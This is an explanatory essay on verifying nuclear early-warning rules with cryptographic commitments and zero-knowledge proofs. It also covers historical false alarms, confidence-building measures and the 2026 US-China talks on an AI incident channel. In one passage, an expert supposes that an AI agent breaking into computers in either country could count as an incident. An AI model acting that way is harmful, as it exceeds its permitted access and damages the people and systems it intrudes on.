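2. Decide. An event arrives with a satellite score of 82 and a radar score of 41, so the rule gives "no alert". The centre chooses another random number q and publishes a commitment to the scores:

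   d = H(82, 41, q)

3. Prove. Once the event is over, the centre reveals the result and publishes a zero-knowledge proof of this statement: "We know thresholds and a random number that give c, and scores and a random number that give d. Applying these thresholds to these scores gives 'no alert'."

4. Check. Anybody can run a standard program that checks the proof against c, d and the result. They learn neither the thresholds nor the scores.

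The random numbers matter because there are only 10,201 possible pairs of thresholds. Without r, a rival could hash every pair in less than a second and see which one gave c.

A simple game shows how you can prove something without revealing anything else. You have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and your chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

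Proofs about software use the same idea. The prover hides the intermediate steps of a calculation, and random challenges would almost certainly expose a false one. Making the proof takes far more computing than running the rule, so the proof suits a later review better than a live alarm. Such proofs are easy to make for a rule with two thresholds and much harder for a large neural network.

Hashes can also protect the centre's records. If each record contains the hash of the previous one, changing an old record changes every later hash. Outsiders who hold yesterday's hash could then detect any change to last year's records, though no log can reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes a protocol that combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to build audit logs whose integrity the public can verify. Publishing only one hash a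 day would keep rivals from learning how many events the centre had recorded.

### What the proof leaves open

A valid proof doesn't show that the rule is good. A centre could commit to thresholds of 0 and 0, alert the president about every cloud, and prove each time that it had followed its rule. It could also prove that both thresholds were above 50 without revealing them, but outsiders would still have to know what a score of 50 meant.

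In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) makes a related objection to Kroll and colleagues. She argues that bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination. A warning rule can likewise reflect its designers' mistaken beliefs about how an enemy would attack.

The data may also be false. In November 1979, NORAD could in principle have proved that it had correctly applied its rule to data showing 1,400 missiles, but the data came from a simulation. A digital signature on each sensor's data would have revealed that the simulated data did not come from a satellite. Signatures would not have helped Petrov, because the images of sunlit cloud did come from a Soviet satellite.

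The hardest problem is that a state could run the committed rule on one computer for foreigners to check, and brief its president from a different one. A taxpayer who faces an audit knows about it and can demand a proof about that decision, but a rival state never sees what a warning centre tells the president. It therefore can't tell whether the proof concerns the advice the president heard.

The method is therefore more useful within a state than between rival states. A legislature could require the centre to publish its commitments, and could send auditors with security clearance to check which computer supplies the briefing room.

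### A notice that never reached the radar crew

Rivals can also share information directly, but it has to reach the right people. On 25 January 1995, officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia detected what looked like a four-stage missile off the coast of Norway. Its altitude and range seemed to match those of an American Trident II, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The object was a Norwegian scientific rocket, which Russia's satellites later helped to identify as harmless.

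Norwegian and American scientists had told 30 countries about the launch, including Russia. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, says nobody passed the information to the Russian radar technicians. The Jamestown Foundation reports that it got lost in the Russian bureaucracy and apparently never reached the missile force's command centre. Officials may also have registered the letter without noticing that this rocket would be much bigger than earlier ones. After hundreds of launches from the same range, they may not have thought another notice from Norway was worth reading closely.

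Accounts of the danger differ. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the portable terminal for communicating with his commanders, for the first time. In an account quoted by Russia Matters, he described instantly contacting the defence minister and his generals and tracking the rocket "from beginning to end". GlobalSpec, an engineering website, quotes Nikolai Devyanin, the briefcase's chief designer, as claiming that the command system was "operating in combat mode" by the time Yeltsin heard. According to GlobalSpec, General Vladimir Dvorkin disagrees with Devyanin about how close Russia came to war.

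Russian newspapers were more sceptical. Days after the launch, Kommersant suggested that Yeltsin had mentioned the briefcase deliberately, to remind the West of Russia's power while its army was struggling in Chechnya. Izvestia reported in 1997 that officers at the warning station had quickly worked out the rocket was no threat. According to EUCOM, the general consensus is that Yeltsin was able to conclude there was no basis for an attack.

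Most likely, the warning system briefly treated the rocket as a possible threat and the alarm reached the president, but he was not close to firing. That is still a poor result for a launch announced weeks earlier. Chatham House concludes that sharing information matters even when relations are friendly, as they were in 1995.

If a notice is handed over four times between offices and each hand-over succeeds 95% of the time, about one notice in five never arrives. The sender could treat a notice as undelivered until the radar crew itself confirms receipt. In January 1999 Norway announced another research rocket, and Russian sensors detected it and confirmed that its path posed no threat.

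Even if a crew receives notice of a launch, the notice may be false. An attacker could announce a scientific rocket and then launch a missile meant to blind the radars. A notice should therefore give the time, place and expected path, so that the crew can compare them with what it sees.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Advance notice of launches is a confidence-building measure. War on the Rocks (2026) defines these measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They usually include no means of verification, but they can still provide evidence, because a state that suddenly departs from its usual behaviour warns others.

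Washington and Moscow have tried several kinds:

- Hotlines. The two countries set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they added centres in both capitals for exchanging notices, and in 2013 extended these to cyber incidents.
- Rules of behaviour. A 1972 agreement aimed to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships at sea.
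- Declarations. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and that their countries must never fight one.
- Data exchange. At the end of 1999, Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado and watched shared warning data, in case the date change confused their computers. The two governments agreed in 2000 to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but never did.

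These measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating can become an end in itself.

Arms control treaties went further by letting states check each other's claims. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed American and Russian inspectors to visit missile bases and count warheads, though the visits stopped in 2020. Counting a missile's warheads doesn't help anyone shoot it down, but reading warning software might show an inspector how to fool it. The software's owner could also install a different version as soon as the inspector left, or keep copies anywhere.

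Zero-knowledge proofs could ease the secrecy problem by letting a state prove facts about its software without revealing the software itself, but they can't find the hidden copies. States can more easily check the software's visible effects, for instance by observing whether a rival's forces stayed calm after an announced launch. This tests the whole decision procedure, but only in the peacetime conditions where it is most likely to do well.

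### The American and Chinese measures of 2026

AI has given Washington and Beijing new reasons to talk. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran.

China and the US held their first AI dialogue that September as part of trade talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue it. *Urgent* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, describes two measures: an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described the same measures but used the term "super intelligence". It said both leaders had agreed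 to use that term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Neither measure includes verification or enforcement.

It is unclear what would count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could count as one. Both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report such cases domestically. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

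As late as 17 November, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the governments as still establishing the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

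Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

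Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. This would be much broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. An unwritten promise reported by one side gives the other side's planners very little to rely on.

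Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) describes a joint declaration in which the three repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The Russian agency's account does not mention human control of nuclear weapons, which the three governments had reportedly been discussing.

The follow-up round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). There seems to be no public confirmation yet that it took place, or any account of what it produced. The autumn's visible results are therefore a plan for a channel and some statements of principle.

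### The Brookings-Tsinghua proposals

Two participants in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing published more specific ideas before the September summit. The Straits Times reports that Tianjiao Jiang proposed explicit red lines, besides the shared definition of human control and the human monopoly on certain cyberattacks. Under these red lines, AI could not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and healthcare would also be protected. He also proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

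The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A red line such as "AI must not attack nuclear command systems" is more specific than that principle, and the victim might be able to see a clear breach. But the victim would still have to work out who was responsible and whether anyone had ordered the attack.

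A hotline could help with that question if somebody answers the call. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that Beijing would, noting that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks Chinese officials won't talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A president facing an alarm has about 23 minutes at most. A hotline might therefore be more useful in a slower crisis, such as a computer intrusion that unfolds over a week.

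The message also has to be believable, because an attacker could also claim that the attack was an accident. Suppose the victim thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If a government would send an apology after 90% of accidents and 60% of attacks, receiving one raises the probability of an accident from 50% to only 60%. Explaining how to stop the agent would make the message more believable, because a deliberate attacker is less likely to share information that would end the attack.

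### Sabotage, evasion and lost deterrence

Openness can help an enemy. If the enemy learns which officers must approve an alert and where they work, it can threaten them or cut their telephone lines. If it knows that an alert needs radar confirmation, it can attack the radars first. Knowing the exact thresholds would help even more, since the enemy could design missiles that stay just below them.

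Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. This is a good argument against relying on unnecessary secrecy, but it applies only partly to warning systems, because a user can change a stolen key in seconds, while a satellite with a known blind spot may have to stay in service for years. Blind spots and thresholds should stay secret, but the requirement for two types of sensor is already public in the United States, and an attack on the radars would itself be a warning.

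The effect on deterrence is harder to judge. A state that admits it would wait for proof before retaliating may look like an easier target, particularly if its forces could not survive a first strike. But secrecy can weaken deterrence too, because a system that guarantees retaliation can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. Outsiders learned about the Soviet Perimeter system, for example, only in the 1990s.

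States can decide what to disclose by asking what a rival could do with it. Launch notices and false-alarm counts help a rival to recognise an accident and are of little use to an attacker. The American false-alarm figures for 1977 to 1983 have been public for decades without obvious harm, and estimates of the likelihood of a war started by mistake still rely on them. Current figures would be more useful, but if they were high, the officials responsible for releasing them would have good reason to keep them secret.
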